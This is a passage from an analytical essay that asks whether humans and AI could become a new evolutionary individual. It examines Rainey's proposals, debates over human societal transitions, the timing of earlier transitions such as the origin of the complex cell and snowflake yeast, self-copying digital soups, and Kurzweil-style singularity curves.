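The result is good evidence that outside conditions can keep a partnership together even when one partner would otherwise crowd out the other. It doesn't show that the partnership would last without those conditions, since the experimenters kept selecting communities until the end. The two strains also had no special way of interacting, so whether a new community matched its parent depended largely on which 100 cells happened to be in the sample. Rainey relies on mathematical models for the next step. In these models, the two types could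 evolve to affect each other's growth differently, and communities came to correct an uneven starting mix. The communities continued to resemble their parents even after the modellers removed the scaffold.

Rainey uses an example to explain why selection should favour better heredity. Suppose that at first only one in ten new communities closely resembles its parent. Then a mutant red cell appears that interacts more with green cells, and half the offspring of communities containing it resemble the parent. Each chosen community has two offspring, so an ordinary one leaves 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 good copies on average, and one with the mutant leaves 2 × 0.5 = 1. If only good copies reproduced, after three cycles the ordinary line would have 0.2³ = 0.008 good copies for each original community, while the mutant line would still have 1, or 125 times as many. The real gap would grow more slowly, because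 the experimenters have 30 places to fill and would have to accept some poor copies. But a change that makes a partnership reproduce more faithfully can spread for that reason alone.

### Children who inherit their parents' AI

Rainey then applies this reasoning to people and their AI devices. People are already units of selection, but their devices are not, because they have no offspring, although they come to differ with use. He imagines a law that requires everyone to have an AI device and to copy its contents to a new device for each child. Along with the parents' genes, the child would inherit algorithms that had adapted to the parents over many years. This would not require engineering anything into the human genome.

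Selection could act on these pairs if the devices affected how many children people had. Rainey notes that phones already influence people's health and choice of partner. The devices would depend on people from the start, and he expects selection on the pairs to make people depend on the devices too, until the law was no longer necessary. He sees a beginning in parents who hand down phones with their apps still installed. He also worries that a state or a religious group could control the copying and add algorithms that steer behaviour towards its own goals.

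One difficulty for this argument is that hammers also affect survival, their designs evolve, and people come to rely on them. Rainey accepts the comparison but replies that a hammer has very little capacity to respond to its owner, whereas AI can learn from a person and prompt immediate changes in what that person does. This is a good reason to expect people and AI to adapt to each other quickly, but it doesn't provide heredity. In his proposal, heredity comes entirely from the rule about copying, and a law could equally require parents to leave their hammers to their children.

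The rule would also have to restrict people's use of AI throughout their lives. Rainey says that people and the microbes in their bodies would evolve as a unit if babies received all their microbes from their mothers and none arrived later. The equivalent for AI would be a child who never switched to a friend's assistant or accepted an update that overwrote what the parents had passed on. Each switch or update of this kind would make the child's pairing with AI less like the parents', much as chance sampling did with the bacteria.

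In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and Hochberg point out that AI increasingly shapes what people see, choose, believe and do. They argue that growing interdependence could turn humans and AI into an integrated individual on which selection acts as a whole. Their main precedent is the eukaryotic cell. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) quotes their suggestion that feedback between humans and AI may make AI "a core architectural element of an emerging collective individual". In a 2025 blog post, Deric Bownds takes them to mean that competition between cultures could turn into faster competition between combinations of culture and AI.

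A press release on the article, published by the German science news service idw, adds that the outcome will depend less on technology than on how societies and institutions shape the relationship. That fits the idea of scaffolding, with laws and institutions in the role of the reeds. But feedback between people and AI explains only how they might come to depend on each other. If the new individual is a whole culture and its AI, it is still unclear what its offspring would be.

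### Which routes would produce offspring

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) asks how a combination of humans and AI could reproduce. People made AI, whereas the microbes that formed the eukaryotic cell had separate ancestries before they met. Rainey calls a transition "autogenic" when a lineage produces a new component from within itself and then makes it part of what parents pass to their offspring.

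He finds partial precedents in biology. A body can produce something that then evolves independently. Some cancers in dogs and Tasmanian devils, for example, spread from one animal to another, and their cells now evolve as separate lineages. These cancers still harm their hosts, but in experiments with bacteria, mutant cells that exploited a simple group could also help it reproduce by starting new groups. The bacterial transition was still fraternal, and neither precedent involves a manufactured object.

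Rainey distinguishes three routes by which humans and AI might become an individual.

| Route | What the AI is like | Does the AI reproduce? | Does the human–AI composite reproduce? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lasting infrastructure | Systems that coordinate human affairs and improve through retraining | No | No |
| 2. Independent AI lineages | Systems that copy themselves, vary and form partnerships with people | Yes, by itself | Yes, if the partners come to reproduce together |
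| 3. Inherited AI | Systems that parents pass on to their children | Only when people copy it for the next generation | Yes |

Rainey places current large language models under the first route because they show "persistence without descent". Developers retrain a model on new data and keep the improvements, so it changes over time without leaving offspring. He compares retraining to Lamarckian inheritance, as Gillings and colleagues do with digital files.

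Engineers copy models, but exact copies do not vary, and the developers decide what the next version will be like. The boundary is less clear when developers modify a model that someone else has released. A popular model can have many altered descendants, which looks more like the second route. Rainey acknowledges that it is hard to separate evolution from design in artefacts, or to say what counts as reproduction.

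AI of the first kind could still affect human evolution, for example if people who worked well with it had more children. Rainey also considers an extreme case in which institutions allow people to reproduce only in conjunction with a particular AI system. Even then, only the people would reproduce. The AI would act as a scaffold, just as the reeds influence which mats survive without producing any mats.

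The second route requires AI that evolves by itself. Researchers have long studied digital organisms that copy themselves and mutate, but if such programs formed a partnership with people, the partners' interests may diverge, as is usual in egalitarian transitions. The third route generalizes the 2023 proposal, and Rainey considers it the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition.

### Whether human societies or language ever qualified

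People became dependent on one another long before they had AI. If that dependence turned societies into evolutionary individuals, it would be a close precedent for humans and AI. Otherwise, growing dependence on AI is weak evidence that a transition has begun.

In *Human societal development*, Carmel (2023) argues that human society is undergoing a transition in individuality, and measures its progress over the past 12,000 years. The largest political unit grew from hundreds of people to more than a billion. Early societies had perhaps two to four occupations, the first Mesopotamian cities had more than ten, and a current United States government list has 5,412. Since those first cities, hardly any group has been able to leave society and survive in complete isolation. Carmel finds similar increases in size, specialisation and dependence in the evolution of multicellular bodies and insect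 colonies. ProSocial World's *Truth and reconciliation for group selection* goes further and calls human evolution a full major transition, arguing that the key step is suppressing competition within groups so that competition between groups becomes the main force.

In *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, the biologist Daniel McShea (2023) doubts that human societies belong in the same series as cells and insect colonies. He first questions whether they have clear enough boundaries. For selection to act on a group, the group must be a distinct unit whose parts interact more with each other than with anything outside it. An organelle belongs to one cell, but a person can belong to overlapping groups such as a family, a tennis club, a workplace and a nation.

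McShea's second reason is that human societies succeed mostly by growing or enduring, and most of them probably leave no daughter societies. Other living things can also succeed in these ways. A stand of aspen can outcompete another by spreading across a hillside, and an organism can outlast its competitors by going dormant. But complex adaptations come mainly from reproduction, which tests many variants at once.

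The other two reasons concern what happens to the parts. In highly integrated individuals, specialisation is usually permanent. Liver cells never turn into nerve cells, but people sometimes change occupations, as when a fireman becomes a pianist. The parts also tend to become simpler, as mitochondria did when they lost most of their genes. McShea finds no comparable loss in humans, who are still physically capable of surviving alone in the wild. This is compatible with Agüera y Arcas's claim that city dwellers could not survive without technology, because a child could learn the skills they lack, whereas a mitochondrion cannot regain its lost genes.

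McShea calls much of his evidence impressionistic and does not rule out a human transition, since societies might have become individuals by a route unlike any earlier one. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, takes a firmer position based on McShea's second reason. He accepts that people have become inseparable from their societies, but points out that a whole does not become able to reproduce just because its parts depend on it. A society that expands at another's expense grows rather than reproduces. He quotes the philosopher Kim Sterelny's remark that "large trees are not thereby fitter for having more cells".

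Some defenders of a human transition respond by choosing a different unit. Dinah Davison and Richard Michod propose groups of cultural traditions that work together, such as the practices needed to make tools, hunt large animals and process the meat. Nejad Kourki replies that traditions are more like an individual's traits than like individuals. I think he is right, because a hunting tradition is something a group does, and the proposal doesn't settle which group is supposed to reproduce.

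Like West and colleagues, Rainey (2026) does not count language as a major transition. He groups it with tools, as a human product that changed the course of human evolution without creating a new unit of selection. Other researchers do count it as a transition. Carmel and colleagues describe Daniel Dor's proposal that humans went through two transitions, first with gestures that represent things and then with language, which let people direct one another's imagination. This argument concerns shared thinking and communication, so it fits the broad definition better than the narrow one.

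Only some of McShea's doubts about societies apply to a person paired with an AI system. The pair would have clearer boundaries than a nation, at least if the AI were private, but the boundaries would blur if millions of people shared one central model. The pair would also reproduce if the person had a child who inherited the AI. His doubts about the parts are harder to answer, since people can still stop using their devices and have not lost any organs as a result of using them.

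### Human generations beside AI development

The red and green experiment took 70 days. At 25 years a generation, 35 human generations would take 875 years. In 2023, Rainey described human–AI transitions as "imminently realizable", which is plausible if he means that a government could impose the scaffold soon. Selection on the pairs would still be slow, because children have to be born and grow up. A transition by this route could therefore change the mechanism of evolution without abruptly changing its pace.

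AI developers replace their models many times during a single childhood, so a system that had adapted to a parent over twenty years would be badly out of date by the time the child had children. Families could keep the old system and fall behind, or replace it and lose much of what the parents had passed on. They might avoid this by moving the parents' records and settings to each new model. Rainey's later account allows for that, since it counts accumulated information as part of the inheritance. But each new model would use the records differently, so generations would probably lose some of their resemblance. Learning within a pair, which could be very fast, does not replace selection among pairs.

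Businesses might offer a faster route. Rainey (2026) observes that they vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. If a business stored its routines, knowledge, and methods for training and making decisions in an AI system, someone could copy the system to a new site and hire new staff, creating a daughter business that resembled its parent. A successful business could have many such daughters without waiting for a human generation to pass. This would also answer McShea's objection that societies leave too few offspring.

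Unlike the parents in Rainey's first proposal, the people in these businesses would be hired and would have their children outside the business, so they would not meet West and colleagues' condition that the parts can replicate only within the whole. Rainey expects the businesses to select, train or keep people who comply with the AI's routines. In terms of the bacterial experiment, the staff would be more like the fresh growth medium in each new well than like either strain of bacteria. The business might become a unit of selection, but humans and AI would not have merged into one.

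### An individual without a single mind

Even if a human–AI composite reproduced as a whole, it might not think as a whole. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, points out that many biological collectives are evolutionary individuals without being cognitive ones. Conversely, a person and an AI system could think together more and more closely without reproducing as a pair.

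Shi describes five levels of integration between people and AI. At the first, a person uses AI for a task and could stop without changing any mental habits. At the second, AI organises or retrieves information, but the person still sets the goals and judges the results. At the third, the person and the AI respond to each other in stable routines, and at the fourth, a shared record of past interactions shapes what both do next. At the fifth, they would jointly maintain a lasting understanding of events that both could revise and that guided many kinds of thought and action. Shi considers the second level common today and the third emerging, while nobody has established the fifth.

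As evidence that a person and an AI had reached that level, Shi would look for cases in which the person's recollection changed the AI's record and the AI's retrieval measurably changed how the person later remembered or reasoned. The contents they shared would also have to carry over from one kind of task to another, with the person still able to correct errors. Dependence alone is not enough, because a driver may be lost without a navigation system even though the system remains an outside aid.

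Under the narrow definition, evidence for a major transition is not evidence for the singularity, or vice versa. Vinge's singularity depends on greater-than-human intelligence, but a reproducing human–AI composite could have very little intelligence, like most of the individuals that evolution has produced. Machines could also surpass human cognition without becoming part of a new unit of selection.

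### What would show that a transition had begun

According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), Rainey aims to explain how biologists could recognise a human–AI transition, not to predict that one will happen. In his account, the decisive change is a new relation between parents and offspring, in which the human–AI composite itself varies, reproduces and passes on its traits. A workshop in Plön will discuss the subject in November 2026.

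Researchers could test this by following families or businesses with their AI systems over several generations. Descendant composites would have to resemble their parents more than they resembled unrelated composites. Shared genes, upbringing or wealth could produce such a resemblance in families, so a good study would compare children who inherited their parents' AI with similar children who did not. The inherited differences would also have to affect how many descendants each composite left.

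The red and green experiment suggests what stronger evidence would look like. Red cells grew more slowly but survived because communities that contained them left more offspring. The equivalent would be a type of AI that spread poorly when people chose freely among systems but became common because the families or businesses that had it left more descendants. If it spread only because users liked it, ordinary competition between products would explain its success.

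If the inheritance continued after a government repealed the law that had imposed it, that would be further evidence, since the composite would then be maintaining its own heredity. Biologists also look for commitments that the parts can't reverse. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, a review of how new individuals form, treats individuality as a matter of degree but says the main threshold is when some members become physically committed to helping others. Greater social control would be a less reliable sign. Carmel predicts that control over individuals will rise as a human transition proceeds, but Nejad Kourki cites work by David Graeber and David Wengrow on early cities that were complex without being strongly centralised.

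Inherited phones and subscriptions do not yet meet these tests. Parents can pass some digital traits to their children this way, but the children can replace them at any time. The practice alone is also not evidence that having one kind of AI causes families to leave more descendants.

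## How abrupt earlier transitions were

Definitions of a major transition don't specify a speed, so counting AI as one is not by itself a reason to doubt a sudden singularity. It is easy to assume that the best-known transitions were gradual because they happened so long ago. Discontinuity here mainly means a break in pace, and whether earlier transitions were abrupt in that sense depends on which part of the transition is timed.

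A transition has at least three stages, and each can last much longer than the one before. The triggering event is the accident or mutation that makes a new arrangement possible. Formation is the period in which the parts become a unit that works and reproduces as a whole. Spread is the period before the new unit changes the world around it.

The trigger for a transition can be ordinary. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* gives the example of chromosomes, which may have evolved simply because linked genes replicate together and so compete less. Chromosomes only later allowed organisms to build networks of genes that would have been impossible with separate genes.

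### The complex cell

Biologists usually suggest that a merger triggered the evolution of the complex cell, when a bacterium ended up inside a host belonging to the archaea, a separate group of microbes. The bacterium's entry may have been a single brief event. It left no fossil, so researchers try to date it from genes. Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025), in *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, studied 135 families of genes that duplicated before the last common ancestor of all living eukaryotes. The two copies of a duplicated gene slowly accumulate differences, which the team converted into dates with a "molecular clock" calibrated against fossils.

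| Event | Billion years ago |
|---|---|
| The host's line splits from its closest known relatives | 3.05–2.79 |
| The bacterium's line splits from its closest known relatives | 2.37–2.13 |
| The merger is under way | about 2.2 |
| The last common ancestor of living eukaryotes | 1.80–1.67 |

Kay and colleagues infer the date of the merger from gene duplications. Eukaryotes keep duplicate genes far more often than prokaryotes do, so the first burst of duplications in the bacterium's genes suggests that it was already living inside the host. On these dates, eukaryotes took a further 400 to 530 million years to form after the merger. Much of the groundwork was laid before it, since 85% of the duplications in genes from the archaeal side are older than the merger. Kay and colleagues conclude that the host already had an internal skeleton, internal membranes and a nucleus, whereas Szathmáry's 2015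 list had put the mitochondrion before the nucleus. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) also doubts that the merger was the decisive step, and suggests that mitochondria sped up the diversification of eukaryotes but were not strictly necessary for their origin.

Speijer (2026), in *Eukaryogenesis*, objects that the molecular clock may have run fast. The bacterium had evolved with oxygen, but the host had not. Once inside, the bacterium would have leaked reactive forms of oxygen that damaged the host's DNA, causing many mutations and favouring any change that repaired the damage. A short burst of rapid change would then look like a long period of slow change. Speijer also asks what happened to the complex hosts that never acquired a mitochondrion. None seems to have left descendants, and the closest archaeal relatives that biologists have grown have no visible internal compartments.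 He accepts that Kay and colleagues may be right, and says that finding an archaeon with a nucleus that can engulf other cells would settle the question. The source of error he proposes is plausible, but he doesn't estimate how much shorter the true timescale would be.

The end point is uncertain too. Molecular clocks have dated critical points in the early history of eukaryotes to anywhere from 2.1 to 0.91 billion years ago, according to Craig, Kumar and Hedges (2023) in *The origin of eukaryotes and rise in complexity*. *Environmental phylogenetics supports a steady diversification of crown eukaryotes* puts the last common ancestor at about 1.78 billion years ago, or about 2.05 billion if a disputed fossil is an early red alga. Combining the older date with Kay and colleagues' date for the merger would shorten the time eukaryotes took to form to roughly 150 million years, although dates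 from separate analyses aren't strictly comparable.

The absence of living intermediates is weak evidence that a transition was fast. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* observes that evolution generally proceeds by small changes, yet major innovations appear to leave gaps between levels of organisation. A jump can produce such a gap, but so can a slow transition whose intermediate forms later went extinct.

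### Multicellular yeast

Multicellularity can begin very quickly, at least in a laboratory. *Competing metabolic strategies in a multilevel selection model* describes an experiment that Ratcliff and colleagues published in 2012. They grew single-celled baker's yeast in a rich liquid and started each new culture with only the cells at the bottom of the last one. This favoured clusters, which sink faster than single cells. After a few transfers, snowflake-shaped clusters dominated. They reproduced by releasing smaller clusters rather than dissolving into single cells.

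According to *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast*, the clusters can evolve in as little as seven days, through a single mutation that disables the gene ACE2. New cells then stay attached to their mother cells. As the cluster grows, tension builds until a branch snaps off and becomes a new cluster. Each new cluster descends from one cell, so its members are usually genetically identical and gain little by competing. The way the cells stick together thus gives the clusters both reproduction and heredity, which in Rainey's pond had to come from the spacing of the reeds.

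The result also held in a second species. *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* repeated the procedure with a dairy yeast separated from baker's yeast by about 100 million years of evolution. Once a day, the experimenters let each culture settle for seven minutes and kept the bottom 6.7%. Clusters had evolved in all ten populations by the tenth round, after about 70 generations.

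Large bodies took much longer to evolve than the first clusters, which took a week. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* reports that snowflake yeast clusters needed 400 to 600 transfers, or more than a year at one transfer a day, to become visible to the naked eye. By then they were 20,000 times larger than their ancestor and 10,000 times tougher. They had evolved more space between cells, stronger bonds and tangled branches, so a cluster no longer broke when a single bond did.

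These times are not estimates for nature. *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* stresses that selecting for fast settling is a convenient way to favour size and is not meant to copy any particular natural cause. The experimenters also applied the same strong selection every day, which would not happen in a pond. In the fossil record, simple many-celled organisms appear by about 1.64 billion years ago, and large animals appear much later. Multicellularity may therefore have begun quickly while its consequences spread slowly.

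### Language

Linguists disagree over whether language had a single trigger. Noam Chomsky has argued that its core is one operation, which joins two elements into a unit that can then be joined to something else. "Old dog", for instance, can become part of "feed the old dog". It seems that such an operation could not exist in part, so he proposed that it arose through a mutation in one individual, probably within the past 200,000 years. Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom argued in 1990 that language could have evolved through many small steps, since even a crude grammar is more useful than none. Some researchers who favour a gradual origin trace language back half a million years or more.

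Szathmáry's list fits the view that language evolved gradually. It places the first words among early humans who scavenged in groups and drove off rivals, followed by a protolanguage, with full syntax only in the last phase. Words do not fossilise, so the evidence for either date is indirect.

Even if the transition to language had a sudden trigger, it would not have seemed sudden to the people living through it. Suppose a language mutation appeared in one person out of 10,000, and its carriers left 1% more surviving children than everyone else. Very roughly, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers would grow by 1% a generation, so carriers would need about 926 generations, or 23,000 years, to become half the population. With a 10% advantage, they would still need about 2,400 years. Consequences such as farming and cities took even longer, arriving tens of thousands of years after people could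 speak.

### Programs that begin to copy themselves

Researchers can watch a transition from start to finish in a computer. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a digital "soup" with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. In every round, or epoch, the computer joined the programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program and split the result in two again. The computer gave the programs no goal or reward. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, but some of these copied a byte from one place to another, so a program could overwrite itself or its partner.

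Self-copying programs took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. The researchers detected a takeover partly by compressing the soup, because a soup full of copies compresses far better than a random one. Once a self-copier began to spread, it typically filled at least half the soup in a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the soup's size. If the copies doubled every epoch, for example, one program would become 65,536, or half the soup, in 16 epochs. In a run that the researchers traced byte by byte, the first self-copier didn't appear until epoch 2,355. Strings of zeros then spread through the soup before a new family of self-copiers took over.

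The speed of a takeover depended on which programs could meet. On a grid where programs interacted only with near neighbours, self-copiers spread as a wave, and the takeover time grew with the length of the grid's sides. Many self-copiers also failed to take over. When the researchers added a handwritten one to a random soup, it led to a takeover within 128 epochs in only 22% of runs.

The takeover is both a break in pace and a change of mechanism. Programs that had been scrambling one another begin to make copies that inherit their traits, so selection can act on them. However, the experiment models a step earlier than any on the biologists' list. Szathmáry points out that the origin of the first hereditary replicators was not itself an evolutionary transition, because Darwinian evolution can't start without them.

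Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other. As part of their evidence, they ran the soup without random mutation, and about half of these runs still ended in a takeover. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), members of the same Google team, revised this conclusion in *BFF*. They built a detector that recognises a self-copier when it first appears. In the soup, they had to check 5 million programs on average to find one, compared with 29 million when they sampled bytes completely at random. But when they drew half the bytes from a set containing the instructions and the number 64, which helps a program line up its copy with its partner, they needed only 94,000. That is about 53 times fewer than in the soup, although the paper gives a factor of 25.

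The tuned search had an advantage over the soup because it used knowledge of what a self-copier needs. Knierim and colleagues also separated the trigger from the spread more clearly by stopping programs from assembling long copied sequences out of earlier ones. Self-copiers still appeared but did not take over. Random variation can therefore produce the first self-copier, but that self-copier cannot spread without interaction.

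Another experiment from the team, described in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026), suggests that a great deal of slow improvement may follow a sudden start. The researchers used random 32-byte programs for the Z80, a real microprocessor, and made programs that solved mathematical problems more likely to interact. The first self-copiers needed all 32 bytes to copy themselves, and as they spread, the number of problems solved fell. A more compact type, which left room for other code, later replaced them, and the number rose. When the researchers removed the instruction that the compact type relied on, another type evolved and replaced the first self-copiers, but much more slowly. Without the mathematical problems, this type had not fully replaced them after ten million epochs.

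Both follow-ups come from the original team, so they are not independent replications. Other researchers have questioned how much of the copying the programs do themselves. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) argues that programs of this kind copy only a description of themselves, because the machinery that builds the copy is part of the rules of their environment. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) notes that the software that runs the programs is fixed. A living cell, by contrast, has to copy its genes and also build the equipment that reads them. The choice of programming language also matters, since Agüera y Arcas and colleagues never saw self-copiers emerge in SUBLEQ, a minimal language.

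### Abrupt in the physicist's sense

In physics, a phase transition is a sharp change in a system's behaviour at a threshold, even though the conditions vary smoothly. In a first-order transition, some property jumps, as density does when water boils. In a second-order transition, the property changes continuously, but its rate of change jumps. For example, iron can gain magnetism gradually from zero as it cools below a critical temperature.

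Muro, Ballesteros and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition*, argue that the complex cell arose through a second-order transition, "abrupt and yet continuous". They compared the average lengths of genes and proteins in 6,519 species. Each building block of a protein takes three letters of DNA, so a gene with only coding DNA is three times as long as its protein. Bacteria and archaea follow this rule. Once average gene length passes about 1,500 letters, average protein length stays at about 500 building blocks, and further growth in genes comes almost entirely from non-coding DNA, some of which regulates how cells use their genes. Muro and colleagues suggest that evolution could no longer produce longer proteins that worked, and that non-coding DNA made it possible to get past this limit.

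A change can be abrupt in the physicist's sense and still take hundreds of millions of years. If L is the average length of a species' genes, the non-coding share is close to zero up to L = 1,500 letters and roughly 1 − 1,500/L above it. It reaches half at 3,000 letters and 98% at the human average of about 68,000. A graph of this share against gene length has a sharp corner at 1,500. But in Muro and colleagues' model, average gene length grows by about 0.1% every million years, so the non-coding share takes nearly 690 million years to rise from zero to half, as genes lengthen from 1,500 letters to 3,000.

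The model dates the crossing to about 2.6 billion years ago, which Muro and colleagues consider close to the origin of eukaryotes. By Kay and colleagues' dates, the crossing came about 400 million years before the merger. Muro and colleagues acknowledge that they reconstruct the past from living species, and that their model leaves out important processes such as one species splitting into two.

Similar proposals cover other transitions. *Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life* treats all the major transitions as phase transitions in the strict physical sense. But it also counts every beneficial mutation that spreads to a whole population as a small phase transition, so the label alone does not indicate a great break. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) conjectures that some transitions had to pass through narrow, unstable states to reach new ways of coding information,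 and that lineages which missed them stagnated.

*The Biological Big Bang model for the major transitions in evolution* argues most directly that a major transition can also be a discontinuity. It proposes that each transition with an "explosive" burst of new forms marks a boundary between two qualitatively different evolutionary processes. If so, the transition and the change of process are the same event, and it makes no sense to ask whether that event is a transition or a discontinuity.

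### When an infinity marks a real event

Gelation, in which a liquid sets into a gel, shows that even a divergence can correspond to something real. The process can be pictured with a million loose buttons on a floor. Someone repeatedly picks two at random and ties them together with thread. A cluster of ten buttons and a cluster of five can be joined in 10 × 5 = 50 ways, so clusters merge at a rate proportional to the product of their sizes. We can measure time by the average number of threads attached to each button.

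Let M be the average size of the cluster that a randomly chosen button belongs to. To calculate it, square the size of every cluster, add up the squares and divide by the number of buttons. (Mathematicians call this the second moment of the size distribution.) When clusters of sizes i and j merge, the sum of squares rises by (i + j)² − i² − j² = 2ij. The rate of such mergers is itself proportional to ij, and adding up all the pairs gives

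dM/dt = M²

This has the same form as the equation for divergence. Every button starts alone, so M = 1 at time 0 and the solution is M = 1/(1 − t). M reaches 10 at time 0.9 and infinity at time 1.

At time 1, one cluster, the gel, starts to take over a sizeable share of all the buttons. M can't exceed a million, the number of buttons, so it never becomes infinite. The first equation fails because it assumes that no single cluster holds a significant share of the total. After time 1, the gel's share g follows a different equation, g = 1 − e^(−gt), which gives 58% at time 1.5 and 80% at time 2. The person tying the threads notices no change in the task. The ordinary average, buttons per cluster, is also little use as a warning, since it is only 2 when the gel forms.

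The date at which a model goes to infinity can therefore be the date of a real, finite event at which the model stops applying, so the infinity is no reason to dismiss the date. However, the date depends heavily on the rule for merging.

| Rate at which two clusters merge | Equation for M | M at time 0.9 | M at time 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for every pair | dM/dt = 1 | 1.9 | 2 |
| Proportional to the sum of their sizes | dM/dt = 2M | 6.0 | 7.4 |
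| Proportional to the product of their sizes | dM/dt = M² | 10 | infinite |

Only the product rule produces a gel at a finite time. Applying it to AI would require defining the particles (models, companies or pieces of software, for example) and how to measure their size. It would also require data showing that the particles combine at a rate proportional to the product of their sizes, and a reason to expect this to continue until the critical date. A shortage of chips or electricity could slow the merging before then.

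A fast takeover alone would not make a transition a singularity. Knierim and colleagues say that a soup "gelates" when self-copiers take it over, but copiers that double at a steady rate grow only exponentially until they run out of space, so their number never diverges. The analogy with gelation is also weak for what happens after the takeover. In the button-and-thread model of gelation, the share of buttons in the gel is easy to calculate because the threads are always tied in the same way, whereas Vinge expected machines to change the process of invention.

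## Whether change has been speeding up toward a date

Kurzweil's case for a singularity depends on how closely transitions follow one another, which is separate from how quickly each one happens. A sudden switch to much shorter gaps between transitions would be a break in pace, while gaps that keep shrinking by a constant factor would point to a date by which the rate of transitions grows without limit. Researchers have looked for both patterns in lists of milestones and in estimates of economic growth.

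### Two lists of milestones

Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity" plots how long ago each milestone happened against the time until the next one, on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line that slopes down toward the present. One version uses 27 milestones from a list that Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, published in 2002. They run from the origin of the Milky Way 10 billion years ago to the internet and the human genome, which Modis dated to about 1995. Others include the first complex cells (2 billion years ago), flowering plants (139 million), the first orangutan (16.5 million), farming (11,000) and the steam engine (225).

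At almost the same time, Alexander Panov, a physicist in Moscow, drew up a list of 20 milestones, from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, compared the two lists and found that Modis and Panov had used none of the same sources. Only the origin of life has much the same name and date in both lists.

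Panov turned each gap into a rate by dividing one by the number of years to the next milestone, so a gap of 100 years becomes 0.01 milestones a year. Korotayev did the same with Modis's list and then searched for the end date that made a simple curve fit best. The result was

y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where y is the number of milestones a year and t is the calendar year. The fit was almost perfect, with an R² of 0.9989 on a scale where 1 means that every point lies on the curve. Panov's list gave nearly the same curve, with an end date of 2027 and an R² of 0.9991.

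The formula gives about one milestone per century when 200 years remain, one per millennium when 2,000 years remain, and one per billion years when 2 billion remain, so each gap takes up roughly half the remaining time. The curve also satisfies dy/dt = y²/2.054, which is the equation for divergence with a different constant. The milestones Kurzweil borrowed from Modis follow a curve that diverges at a specific date, although he calls the trend exponential.

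Korotayev does not expect technology to speed up enormously in 2029. He takes the date as a sign of an inflection point, at which a long acceleration gives way to slowing. His main reason comes from world population. In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to population since the year 1, and it went to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. With rounded constants, their formula is

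N = 215,000 / (2027 − t)

where N is in millions of people. For 1970 it gives 3.8 billion, close to the true figure. For 2020 it gives 30.7 billion, about four times the number of people then alive. Population left the curve in the early 1970s, half a century before the predicted date.

Korotayev argues that milestones and population belong to one process. He cites calculations by Alexey Fomin, who found that population grew by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8 from one of Panov's milestones to the next, while the gaps between milestones shrank by about the same factor. More people produce more inventions, which support more people. If milestones and population are linked this way, the milestones should have started to fall behind their curve when population did. But the link can only apply to the human part of the lists, and most of the 4 billion years in Panov's series passed before humans existed.

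### Why the curve may always seem to end now

The technology writer Kevin Kelly doubts that such charts reveal a date at all. In a blog post from about 2006, The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, he points out that Kurzweil's chart stopped some decades before the present. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line, the singularity appeared to be happening at that very moment. Kelly adds that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have pointed to 1800. (Franklin died in 1790, but anyone alive at the time would do.)

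An invented list shows how this can happen. Each event is ten times more recent than the last.

| Event | Years before 2026 | Years until the next event |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 | 900,000 |
| B | 100,000 | 90,000 |
| C | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| D | 1,000 | 900 |
| E | 100 | 90 |
| F | 10 | 9, if the pattern continues |

On Kurzweil's scales, these events lie on a perfectly straight line. After F, the remaining gaps would be 9 years, 0.9 years, 0.09 years and so on, which add up to 10 years. The series therefore ends in 2026, the year the list counts back from.

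Part of Kelly's argument holds only for exponential growth, which these milestones do not follow. Franklin could also fit the end date, as Korotayev did, instead of assuming that the series ends in his own day. Suppose someone living just after event C knows only A, B and C. From the gaps of 900,000 and 90,000 years, this person could infer that the next gap will be 9,000 years, then 900, and so on, for a total of 10,000 years. They would correctly put the end 10,000 years in the future. Slate Star Codex's *1960*, a blog essay about long-run economic growth, similarly claims that an ancient Egyptian or Roman economist with modern methods would have predicted an infinity in the early 21st century, give or take a century or two.

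This reply works only if everyone uses the same list. A chronicler in 1026 who knew the recent past in detail and the distant past only in outline might pick one event from 10 years earlier, one from 100 years earlier, and so on up to a million years. If she fitted the end date to her list, she would get 1026, with a perfect fit. Fitting the end date avoids having to assume it, but it can't remove a bias towards recent events in the choice of milestones.

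The real lists seem to have this bias. Of Modis's 27 milestones, 19 concern apes or humans, and 11 fall within the past 36,000 years. Only three or four match anything on Szathmáry's list of major transitions. Modis includes the first orangutan but leaves out insect colonies, and he gives one entry to the whole period from the Cambrian explosion to the first trees and reptiles. Modis and Panov used different sources, so neither can have copied the other's errors, but both could easily have divided recent history more finely than ancient history.

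The high R² is also less impressive than it looks. The rates in Modis's list rise by a factor of more than a hundred million, and over a range that wide, even large errors barely lower R² on a logarithmic scale. By a rough calculation, R² would still be above 0.98 if every gap missed the curve by a factor of two.

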